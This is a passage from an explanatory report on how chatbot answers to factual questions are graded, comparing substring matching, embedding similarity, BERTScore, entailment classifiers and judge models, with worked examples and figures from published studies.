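In Czech, "Jan chodí do práce" means "Jan goes to work", and "Jan nechodí do práce" means "Jan doesn't go to work". The sentences differ only by the prefix "ne-", and Makaiová and colleagues expect embedding-based measures to rate them as highly similar. They use the pair as an illustration and didn't measure its similarity, but tests in English support their expectation.

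Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. Over a large set of sentences, the models scored nearly perfect paraphrases above the negation 77% of the time. When people had judged the paraphrase only roughly equivalent to the original, the negation scored higher in 52% of cases. Many correct replies are loose paraphrases of this kind.

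A negation can be even harder to detect in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants. Adding "very well", which barely changes the meaning, gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

One reason may be how researchers define similarity. Cao points out that a standard rating scale for sentence pairs runs from "on different topics" to "completely equivalent" and has no rating for contradiction. Two sentences that disagree about the same topic are therefore rated near the top.

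The way people write test sentences also helps explain why embeddings score negations above paraphrases. A negation usually changes one word, while a paraphrase changes most of them, so even a measure that only counted shared words would score the negation higher. To separate the effects of wording and meaning, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared opposites and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine embedding setups then scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. Embeddings can therefore carry useful information about negation, but differences in wording often outweigh it.

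This is little help to a grader, which can't control how replies are worded. Frias also tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building software on language models, at its default threshold of 0.8. Depending on the embedding setup, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, and it accepted correct answers at most 17.5 percentage points more often. The test was small, with 80 pairs of texts written for the purpose, but a gap that narrow makes the grader close to useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

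Developers can reduce the problem by changing the embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training on examples of negation and hedging. Cao leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the vector entries that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. The embeddings then handled negation better, but Cao uses the adjusted weights only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic.

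### The Great Wall replies again

If the key is the single word "false", cosine similarity and BERTScore should both accept reply 1 ("False."). Depending on the threshold, they might also accept replies 2 ("No, that isn't true.") and 4 ("This is a myth."), which substring matching always rejects. Reply 3 wrongly says the wall can be seen from the Moon. Its cosine similarity would probably be low because most of it is unrelated to the word "false". BERTScore would find a good match for "false" in it, so its recall would be high, but the other words would lower its precision.

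Writing the key as a full sentence could make the grading worse. If the key were "The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon", only the wrong reply would mention the wall or the Moon, so cosine similarity and BERTScore would both tend to rank that reply above the three correct ones.

An entailment classifier should label reply 3 a contradiction of this key. But it would probably label "This is a myth" neutral, because the reply doesn't include the claim it refers to. So the program first has to combine the claim and the reply into a statement such as "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon". A good classifier should then accept the three correct replies and reject the wrong one.

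### Choosing a threshold

Moving the threshold can change a model's score dramatically. The next table uses constructed similarities for six imaginary replies, four of them correct:

| Reply | Constructed similarity | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.94 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B (wrong) | 0.88 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
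| C (correct) | 0.81 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| D (correct) | 0.66 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| E (wrong) | 0.57 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| F (correct) | 0.42 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| **Score (truly 67%)** | | **17%** | **50%** | **67%** | **100%** |
| **Wrong grades** | | **3** | **3** | **2** | **2** |

A threshold of 0.6 wrongly accepts B and wrongly rejects F. These errors cancel out, so the overall score is exactly right. No threshold can grade all six replies correctly, because B is wrong but scores higher than three of the correct replies.

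Santilli and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the threshold in real data. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well graders agreed with people on 450 short answers. At a threshold of 0.9, which earlier researchers had used, cosine similarity agreed with people no better than chance (a kappa of 0), apparently because it gave nearly every answer the same grade. At 0.4, kappa was between 0.47 and 0.50.

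A threshold that works well on one set of questions may not work on another. At the same threshold of 0.4, kappa was about 0.5 on questions people had typed into Google but at most 0.13 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Frias found that the best threshold also depends on wording, differing by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few.

Thresholds for BERTScore have a further complication. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version:

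rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would be rescaled to 0.50. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported threshold unless the paper says whether it applies to raw or rescaled scores. The safest approach is to set the threshold on hand-graded replies from the same test, then check it on other hand-graded replies.

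### How well the graders agree with people

BERTScore agreed poorly with human graders in the research behind *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025), a method for combining judge models. An earlier version, *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), gives detailed results for four models' answers to four sets of factual questions. Three graduate students graded the answers, and their majority verdict was the standard for comparison. BERTScore's kappa with that verdict averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.56. Substring matching averaged 0.48 and did better in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and question set.

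BERTScore's errors were mostly wrong answers it accepted, while substring matching's were mostly correct answers it rejected. On one set of questions, people marked 54% of GPT-3.5's answers correct, while BERTScore accepted 80% and substring matching about 34%. These figures and the kappas imply that BERTScore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 64% of the wrong ones, while substring matching accepted 62% of the correct answers and almost none of the wrong ones.

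BERTScore can also produce an accurate overall score by luck. On another set, it gave Llama 3.1 70B 63%, close to the human figure of 67%, although about a third of its individual grades were wrong. Badshah and Sajjad used a threshold of 0.5, which they call arbitrary, so a better one might have reduced the errors.

Santilli and colleagues did tune BERTScore's threshold to match people as closely as possible, and its agreement was still very low. Four people graded each of their 450 answers, which came from a small Qwen model:

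| Grader | Kappa with each person |
|---|---|
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| All the key's words appear in order | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Judge model (Qwen2.5 72B) | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 |

A simple word-matching rule, close to substring matching, easily beat both embedding methods. AlignScore, a trained classifier, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and it matched a far larger judge model. This is strong evidence that trained classifiers grade short factual answers well, but weaker evidence that they grade verdicts well, because a reply may mention a claim, qualify it and then reject it.

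BERTScore did better in its original tests because the task was easier. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether it ranked translation and captioning systems as people did. A measure can rank systems well by averaging over many sentences and still judge poorly whether a single answer is correct.

### Longer replies get lower scores

Embedding methods also tend to give longer answers lower grades. In Santilli and colleagues' study, the correlation between an answer's length and its grade was about −0.7 for BERTScore and −0.5 for cosine similarity with the lower threshold. It was only −0.1 for AlignScore and about zero for the judge model, so the longer answers were probably not much less accurate.

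This bias can mislead researchers about how well a method predicts a model's errors, as well as about the model's accuracy. Santilli and colleagues studied such methods. Counting the words or characters in an answer seemed competitive when embedding methods graded the answers, but it came last when AlignScore or the judge model graded them.

The effect could be large in fact-checking, where the answer key may be one word and the reply several paragraphs. A chatbot that explains its verdict could score lower than one that gives the same verdict alone. Rahnamoun and Shamsfard found in *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges* that summarising long answers before grading improved both word matching and semantic grading. But the summary has to preserve the verdict, or it will introduce a new error.

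### Cost and reliability

Semantic graders need little computing power. The main embedding models in Cao's study have between 109 million and 560 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. A fixed model should also give the same pair of texts the same score every time. Judge models need much more computing power and, as Yue, Mao and colleagues note in *QAEval*, are sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

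Entailment classifiers keep much of this advantage and can detect contradictions that embeddings miss, though not always reliably. Frias tested both on rewritten instructions, some of which had changed meaning. In one, "withhold the study drug" had become "administer the study drug", yet the cosine similarity was 0.96. On the first set of instructions, an entailment classifier scored a faithful rewrite above an altered one 83% of the time, compared with 29% for cosine similarity. On a second set, written separately, the classifier did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and cosine similarity 27%. The sets contained only five and ten faithful rewrites, so these figures are rough. But a developer who had tested the classifier only on the first set would have greatly overestimated its reliability on the second.

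## How does a judge model grade a reply, and when is it wrong?

A judge model grades replies by following written instructions called a rubric. In two studies from 2025, judges that had an answer key agreed with human graders on 86% to 95% of replies to factual questions. But a small change to the rubric can reverse many grades, and some judges accept a large share of wrong answers. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more judges helps.

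### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt usually contains the claim or question, the answer key, the reply and the rubric. The judge returns a score, a category or a label such as "CORRECT", often with a sentence of explanation, and a program collects the results.

A judge's labels can be ambiguous in fact-checking. If a judge reads the reply "False." and returns "incorrect", the label may mean that the reply is wrong or that the claim is false. Labels such as "agrees with the key" and "disagrees with the key" avoid this.

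Some researchers give the judge no reference answer, so it has to check the claim from its own knowledge and can make any of the mistakes that chatbots make when they check facts. If it shares a false belief with the model it is grading, it will probably accept the error. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, cite a 2024 test in which judges missed deliberately added faults in more than half of cases, but did better when they had a reference answer.

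A judge with a key may still use its own knowledge. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared GPT-4's grades with human grades on a set of search-engine questions. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 for substring matching. They suspected that GPT-4 was reasoning about the facts instead of just comparing the reply with the key. When they told it not to "overthink" and to ignore wider questions of factuality, kappa rose to 0.73. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge, so researchers need to test such wording on the judge they plan to use.

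A judge's outside knowledge can occasionally help. If an old answer key still names Alex Chriss as the head of PayPal, a judge with information about his successor could accept an up-to-date reply. But the same judge might overrule correct keys, and its grades would no longer measure how often the model's replies matched the key.

### Three rubrics for the Great Wall replies

Given the Great Wall claim and the key "false", a judge should accept replies 1, 2 and 4 and reject reply 3, as it would under the first rubric in the table below. The other two columns show the grades a judge would give if it followed a different rubric exactly. In the last column, the key is "False, because the Moon is too far away".

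| Reply | The final verdict must match the key | Any part may match the key | The reply must include everything in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False." | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| "No, that isn't true." | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| "Some call this false, but the wall can be seen from the Moon." | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| "This is a myth." | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| **Score** | **75%** | **100%** | **0%** |

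A judge could therefore understand all four replies perfectly and still produce a useless score. Researchers have used wording close to that of the second and third rubrics, though both may look exaggerated.

### Lenient and strict rubrics in use

The lenient wording comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o the question, the reply, a correct answer and an incorrect answer. They told it to accept the reply if "ANY part" of the reply matched the correct answer, and to reject the reply only if it matched the incorrect answer or contradicted the correct one.

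The researchers reasonably wanted to avoid penalising chatty models for long-winded replies. But reply 3 in the Great Wall example meets both conditions, because it mentions that some people call the claim false and then contradicts the answer key. The rubric has no rule for this case, so the grade depends on which instruction the judge follows.

Developers who use promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, can choose a ready-made rubric with five categories. As promptfoo's *Evaluating factuality* explains, the judge decides whether the reply

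- contains less information than the key but is consistent with it
- contains more information but is consistent with it
- contains the same details
- disagrees with the key
- differs from the key in ways that don't affect factuality.

By default, a reply fails only if the judge model puts it in the disagreement category. Developers can assign lower scores to the other categories, such as 0.8 for added information, but any score above zero still passes.

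This rubric largely leaves claims that a reply adds to the key unchecked. In one of promptfoo's examples, the key is that Paris is the capital of France, and the reply adds that it has been the capital since 987. The reply passes, even though nothing in the key confirms the date. The rubric also has no category for refusals. A judge might well pass "I can't verify that" because it doesn't contradict any key.

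Gharsallah and colleagues used a stricter rubric with scores from 1 to 5. A reply scores 5 only if it covers every essential point without errors, omissions or invented information. A 4 allows very minor omissions, and a 3 is for replies that are mostly correct but have some inaccuracies or gaps. Converting these scores to right or wrong also requires choosing a pass mark.

To see how much the rubrics differ, suppose the key is "False. The Moon is about 380,000 kilometres away, and seeing the wall from there would take eyesight 17,000 times sharper than normal." A model gives the right verdict and the right figure for eyesight, but puts the Moon only 38,000 kilometres away. The first row shows how a judge should grade this reply under each rubric, and the other rows change the fault:

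| Fault in the reply | Ibrahim and colleagues | promptfoo's default | Gharsallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong distance | accepts | fails | about 3 out of 5 |
| Leaves out the distance | accepts | passes | 3 or 4 out of 5 |
| Adds a detail that isn't in the key | accepts | passes | 3 or 4 out of 5 |

A model can improve its score under promptfoo's default by giving fewer details, because a reply that omits the distance passes, while one that gets it wrong fails. Both replies lose marks under the strict rubric.

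The best grade depends on the purpose of the test. The reply with the wrong distance should pass if researchers want to know how often a chatbot reaches the right verdict, but not if they want to know whether readers can trust its explanations. The safest approach is to list only what a reply must contain in the answer key, and to state in the rubric how to treat errors in everything else.

### How often judges agree with people

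Ibrahim and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against two of the study's authors, who each graded 235 replies using the same criteria. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% of the replies and with the other on 86.0%, while the two authors agreed with each other on 95.7%. The comparison shows that GPT-4o applied the lenient rubric roughly as the two authors intended, but it can't show that the rubric was good.

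Long replies are not always harder for a judge model to grade. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), models answered 3,000 factual questions, first one at a time in short replies and then five at a time in long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies against an answer key and was told to compare meaning instead of wording. It agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short replies and 94.8% of the long ones. This is encouraging for fact-checking, where embedding methods tend to grade long replies lower.

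A much larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), had less encouraging results, but it measured something different. It tested 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, MT-Bench, people compare two replies and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. The judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 points for each judge.

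Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. They put chance agreement at about a third because there are three possible labels. At that rate, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, but they report about 0.48 for a judge with about that much raw agreement.

Ties probably explain much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call 20 of 100 comparisons a tie and split the other 80 evenly between the first and second reply. Suppose also that the judge never declares a tie, picks each reply half the time, and agrees with people on 85% of those 80. It then agrees with them on 68 of the 100 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement by chance would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40),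 or about 0.47, even though the raw figure for the same grades is 85%.

Neither number measures how well a judge would grade a fact-check, because people may prefer a reply for its tone or layout. JudgeBench, another test in the study, is closer to fact-checking because its labels depend on which of two replies is objectively correct. The judges differed far more on this test, with a kappa of 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.31 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, so predicting people's preferences well is weak evidence that a judge can grade facts.

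Consistency is also a poor reason to trust a judge. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, with a reliability score of 0.99 out of 1, but it was one of the three worst judges on JudgeBench. It also had the strongest tendency to favour a reply because of its position in the prompt, which can't happen when a judge grades one reply at a time. The judges showed almost no tendency to favour longer replies.

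### Counting the errors in a long answer

A single verdict on a long answer hides how many errors it contains. An alternative is to split the answer into claims first. The version in RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, works in four steps:

1. A model splits the reply and the key into individual claims.
2. It checks each claim in the reply against the key. The share that the key supports is the precision.
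3. It checks each claim in the key against the reply. The share that the reply covers is the recall.
4. A program combines the two into F1.

The reply with the wrong distance to the Moon contains three claims (the verdict, the distance and the eyesight), and so does the key. Two of the three match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. If the reply left out the distance, its precision would be 1, its recall 0.67 and its F1 0.80.

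Gharsallah and colleagues compared this method with judges that score the whole answer at once. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a paragraph-long answer, and made five versions of every answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version changed more facts. They used a rank correlation to measure how consistently the scores fell as the errors increased, where −1 means that every increase in errors lowered the score.

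The six direct judges scored between −0.70 and −0.86, while the three claim-splitting systems scored between −0.94 and −0.96. Llama 3.3 70B improved from −0.86 to −0.94 when it split answers into claims and an entailment classifier compared them, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole difference. All the direct judges were fairly old open models, and a current one might do better.

The test also suits claim-splitting unusually well, because the researchers added errors by changing more and more facts, and claim-splitting counts how many facts match. The direct judges could give only whole-number scores from 1 to 5, which makes ties more likely.

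More importantly, the number of errors in a reply often has no bearing on whether it answers the question correctly. One question was "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The second, third and fourth versions of the answer contain wrong dates and other mistakes but still name Britain. Only the fifth names Spain instead. A grader that accepted the first four and rejected the fifth would be ideal for scoring answers to the question but would do badly on this test. Claim-splitting is therefore better for measuring an explanation's accuracy, while a direct judge may be adequate for checking a verdict.

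### Lenient judges and hedged answers

Two rates describe a judge's errors better than overall agreement does. One is its acceptance rate for correct replies, and the other is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong replies it accepts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured both on 1,000 GPT-4 answers to trivia and search-engine questions. People had marked 844 correct and 156 wrong.

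The researchers also added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the answers without changing their content. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted when it had the key:

| Judge | Correct answers | Correct answers with a hedge | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 77% | 15% | 10% |
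| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 89% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% | 18% | 11% |

Without hedges, Llama 3 8B accepted more than half of the wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo was much stricter, but it also rejected 13% of the correct ones.

A lenient judge inflates the scores of weak models most, which makes the gap between good and bad models look smaller than it is. GPT-4 was right on 84% of these questions. Llama 3 8B, the lenient judge, would have scored it at 89%, which happened to be closer than GPT-4 Turbo's 74%. But if a weaker model were right on 30% of the questions and the judges' error rates stayed the same, Llama 3 8B would score it at 66% and GPT-4 Turbo at 32%. Researchers can correct for this statistically if they know how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

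Hedging had a large effect on some judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, adding a hedge to every answer would have cut GPT-4's score from 81% to 64%, even though the answers were otherwise the same. Human graders were equally accurate with and without hedges. Lee and colleagues tried changing the prompt, which helped but did not solve the problem.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all five judges date from 2024 or earlier. The larger models, except GPT-4o, were generally less sensitive to hedging. Anyone using a newer judge can easily repeat the test by adding "I'm not certain, but" to a few dozen graded replies and checking whether the grades change. The rubric should also state whether "This is probably false" counts as a verdict of "false", because people could reasonably disagree.

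### A judge's own family, and its version

Judges may be too generous to their own replies. Verga and colleagues compared several judges' scores with human grades on Bamboogle, a set of questions that take more than one step to answer. Each model that also served as a judge overrated its own replies more than the other judges did. The study tested only a handful of 2024 models, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is today. Choosing a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison easily avoids the problem.

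Switching to another company's judge can remove the favouritism, but the new judge is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often leading judges erred on the same pairs of replies. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

Changing the judge's version can also change the scores. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. If researchers upgrade the judge between two tests, the chatbots may seem to improve or get worse when only the grading has changed. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so a judge can change even if its name stays the same. They ran all their tests within five weeks and did not measure how much the judges drifted.

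A model that researchers download and run themselves can't change in this way, and it isn't necessarily a worse judge. With extended reasoning turned off for both models, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a kappa of 0.72 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.4. But a judge that never changes will eventually be worse than newer ones. Researchers can also save every reply and grade the old ones again whenever the judge changes, which keeps the comparison fair but takes more grading.

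### Do several judges help?

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote among them should be more accurate than one judge. Verga and colleagues tested this with a panel of three small models from different companies. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run.

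GPT-4 was a weak baseline, though, since its kappa on the first set was lower than that of any panel member. Compared with the best member's kappa on each set, the panel's was 0.014 higher on the first, 0.004 higher on the second and 0.006 lower on the third. The panel's main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which member would be best.

Later studies explain why the gains are so small. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much independent evidence as this number of unrelated judges:

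n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

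Newer models are more accurate, but they share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on one set of paired replies, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached only 93%. On another set, about the safety of replies, the majority vote was 68% accurate, below the judges' average of 71%.

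Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more varied, but weak judges are wrong more often. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, producing a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93% for three leading models alone. They also tried two methods of giving less weight to agreement among similar judges, but neither did better than a simple majority on eight sets of factual claims.

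None of these later tests had judges grade a reply against an answer key, where they may err less often and in different ways. But the tests are a good reason not to treat ten judges' grades of 100 replies as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 paired replies from one part of their data. Treating every grade as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a proper test produced one in 52%.

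A panel of judges may be more useful for finding doubtful grades than for settling them. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. A person who checked every disputed item would have found about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to read two-thirds of the test.

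## How far apart are the scores that different graders give the same replies?

In a 2024 study, the same 400 answers from GPT-4 Turbo scored from 58% to 98%, depending on the grader. People marked 91.5% correct. A grader that makes the same errors for every model can give inaccurate scores and still rank the models correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when a grader works better on one model's writing style than on another's, which is a serious risk when chatbots give verdicts in free text.

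### Nine models and 400 trivia questions

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, put 400 trivia questions to nine models, all of them now old. People graded every answer. The team then graded the same answers by exact match, by substring matching and with eleven judge models, which saw the accepted answers and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows the percentage of answers that some of these graders accepted:

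| Model that answered | People | Exact match | Substring matching | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama 2 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 58.25 | 70 | 90 | 97.75 |
| Llama 2 70B base | 83.75 | 63.75 | 68 | 82.5 | 92 |
| Llama 2 13B base | 72.75 | 56 | 60 | 71.5 | 85.25 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 72.25 | 36.25 | 59.5 | 73 | 90.75 |
| Mistral 7B base | 71.75 | 59.5 | 57.25 | 69.75 | 84 |
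| Llama 2 7B base | 62.5 | 46.75 | 50.75 | 60.5 | 80.5 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 60.75 | 20.25 | 44 | 56.5 | 83.25 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.5 | 0.25 | 46.25 | 59 | 70.75 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56 | 24 | 39 | 54.5 | 80.5 |

The human grades are a good standard here because people rarely disagreed about such short answers. In a trial with 1,200 answers, three graders agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average.

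Exact match penalized the chat models most. These models have had extra training to hold conversations, and they often wrote more than the few words requested. In the most extreme case, Llama 2 13B chat, people accepted 226 of 400 answers, while exact match accepted one. Substring matching, which ignores the extra words, accepted 185.

The table's row for Mistral 7B base looks wrong. Its score is higher under exact match than under substring matching, which should accept every answer that exact match accepts. The two programs may have cleaned up the text differently.

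The GPT-4 Turbo judge came within 2.5 points of the human score for eight of the nine models. It showed no sign of favouring its own answers, which it scored slightly lower than people did. The Llama 2 7B judge overrated every model, by between 6 and 25 points. Thakur and colleagues say their best judges were off by at most 5 points, but in their full results two of these judges, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, overrated Llama 2 13B chat by 7.5 and 8.25 points.

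Even good judges often failed to reject answers that were accurate but too vague. For example, one question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and a model answered "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Human graders marked such answers wrong, as their instructions required. The GPT-4 Turbo judge rejected only 34% of them and the Llama 3 70B judge 23%, although both rejected more than 96% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing.

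The prompt for the main test may partly explain this, because it never told the judges that vague answers were wrong. The same problem could easily arise in fact-checking. If the answer key is "false" and a chatbot calls the claim "misleading", a judge without a rule for such replies has to guess whether the researchers would count it as correct.

Thakur and colleagues list the vague answers as 37.3% of the errors they examined, but their shares for all types of error add up to 131%. The figure may be a misprint for 7.3%, which would bring the total to about 100%. Even at 7.3%, vague answers would make up more than half of the wrong answers that the GPT-4 Turbo judge accepted.

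Some of the other judges failed much simpler tests. When the team replaced every answer with "Yes" or "Sure", Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of them. Several judges also sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the key, which exact match and substring matching would always accept.

### Newer models, similar gaps

The gap between substring matching and a judge is still large for more recent models. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RENDER*, tested nine commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions about a user's earlier conversations. They changed the form in which each model received the history and graded the replies by substring matching. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded 31,500 of the same replies as a judge. These are the average scores for the nine models:

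| What the model received | Substring matching | Judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first few turns of each conversation | 6.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 |
| The most recent 800 words or so | 10.3% | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| Relevant facts as data records | 23.0% | 34.1% | 11.1 |
| The full conversations | 37.8% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| Relevant facts as notes in plain English | 46.6% | 57.9% | 11.3 |
| A short record with the current answer | 71.4% | 84.5% | 13.1 |

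(Si and colleagues give the range of gaps as 3.8 to 13.3 points, but their own table gives 3.0 to 13.1.)

Little of the gap comes from punctuation or other formatting. The team also tried a more forgiving program that ignored punctuation and articles and accepted partial matches, but it raised the scores by at most 2.9 points. So most of the disputed replies must have expressed the answer in different words.

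The two graders disagreed on about 12% of replies. Combined with the average scores, this implies that the judge alone accepted about 11% of all replies, and substring matching alone accepted just over 1%. Substring matching accepted some wrong answers. In a separate experiment, one question asked which device the user had got first, and the correct answer was "Samsung Galaxy S22". The model answered that it was a Dell laptop, but the reply passed because it also mentioned the Samsung phone.

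Si and colleagues had no human grades for these replies, so the judge's higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The judge's instructions were to reject a reply when in doubt, which is some reason to trust those scores. A second judge agreed with it on 91% of a sample, but judges often make the same mistakes.

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, graded 15 models' answers with exact match, a form of substring matching and a Llama 3.3 70B judge. The 1,298 questions were about data from online services, such as how many hotel rooms of a certain type were available. Exact match was the strictest method, and the judge was usually the most lenient. Kate and colleagues say the judge had a high false acceptance rate, but they don't give a figure.

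Exact match and substring matching gave scores that were further apart when models wrote the answer themselves than when they wrote a short program to extract it. A model may add an explanation to its answer, while a program prints only what its code specifies. On about 500 questions, one DeepSeek model's replies averaged 1,044 characters, while the reference answers averaged six.

A difference in how wordy models are can look like a difference in ability. By exact match, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was right on 28% of the questions when it wrote the answer and 75% when it wrote a program. It scored zero on the 394 questions that asked for a filtered list, such as all hotels with free parking. Claude 4 Sonnet got 42% of those questions right, so gpt-oss-120b's zero seems more likely to come from a formatting problem than from a complete inability to do the task.

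Strict grading is still the right choice when another program has to read the answer. The program can't use a correct number inside a paragraph, so exact match should reject that reply. The extra sentences do no harm when a person is reading a chatbot's verdict, and they may help.

### One equation for the gap

Three numbers determine a measured score:

measured score = p × a + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the model's true accuracy, a is the share of correct replies that the grader accepts, and f is the share of wrong replies that it accepts. The first term of the sum is the share of all replies that are correct and accepted, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted.

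In the Great Wall example, three of the four replies are correct, so p is 3/4. Substring matching accepts one of the three correct replies, so a is 1/3, and it accepts the one wrong reply, so f is 1. The measured score is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which matches the 50% that substring matching gave. For exact match, a is also 1/3 but f is 0, so the score is 1/4.

Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge follows the instructions on some answers and guesses on the rest. They estimate that Llama 3 70B followed the instructions on 87% of answers and guessed "correct" on 90% of the other 13%. These estimates imply that it accepts 11.7% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.90) and 98.7% of correct ones (0.87 + 0.117).

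People accepted an average of 69.75% of the nine models' answers. Using that figure for p gives these results for three judges:

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Average score from the equation | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.0% | 9.0% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.7% | 11.7% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.7% | 33.7% | 79.7% | 79.4% |

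The close match is mostly a check on the arithmetic, because the rates and the scores come from the same grades. For three of the weaker judges, including Llama 2 7B, the published estimates give averages more than 11 points below the actual averages, so at least some of those estimates must be wrong.

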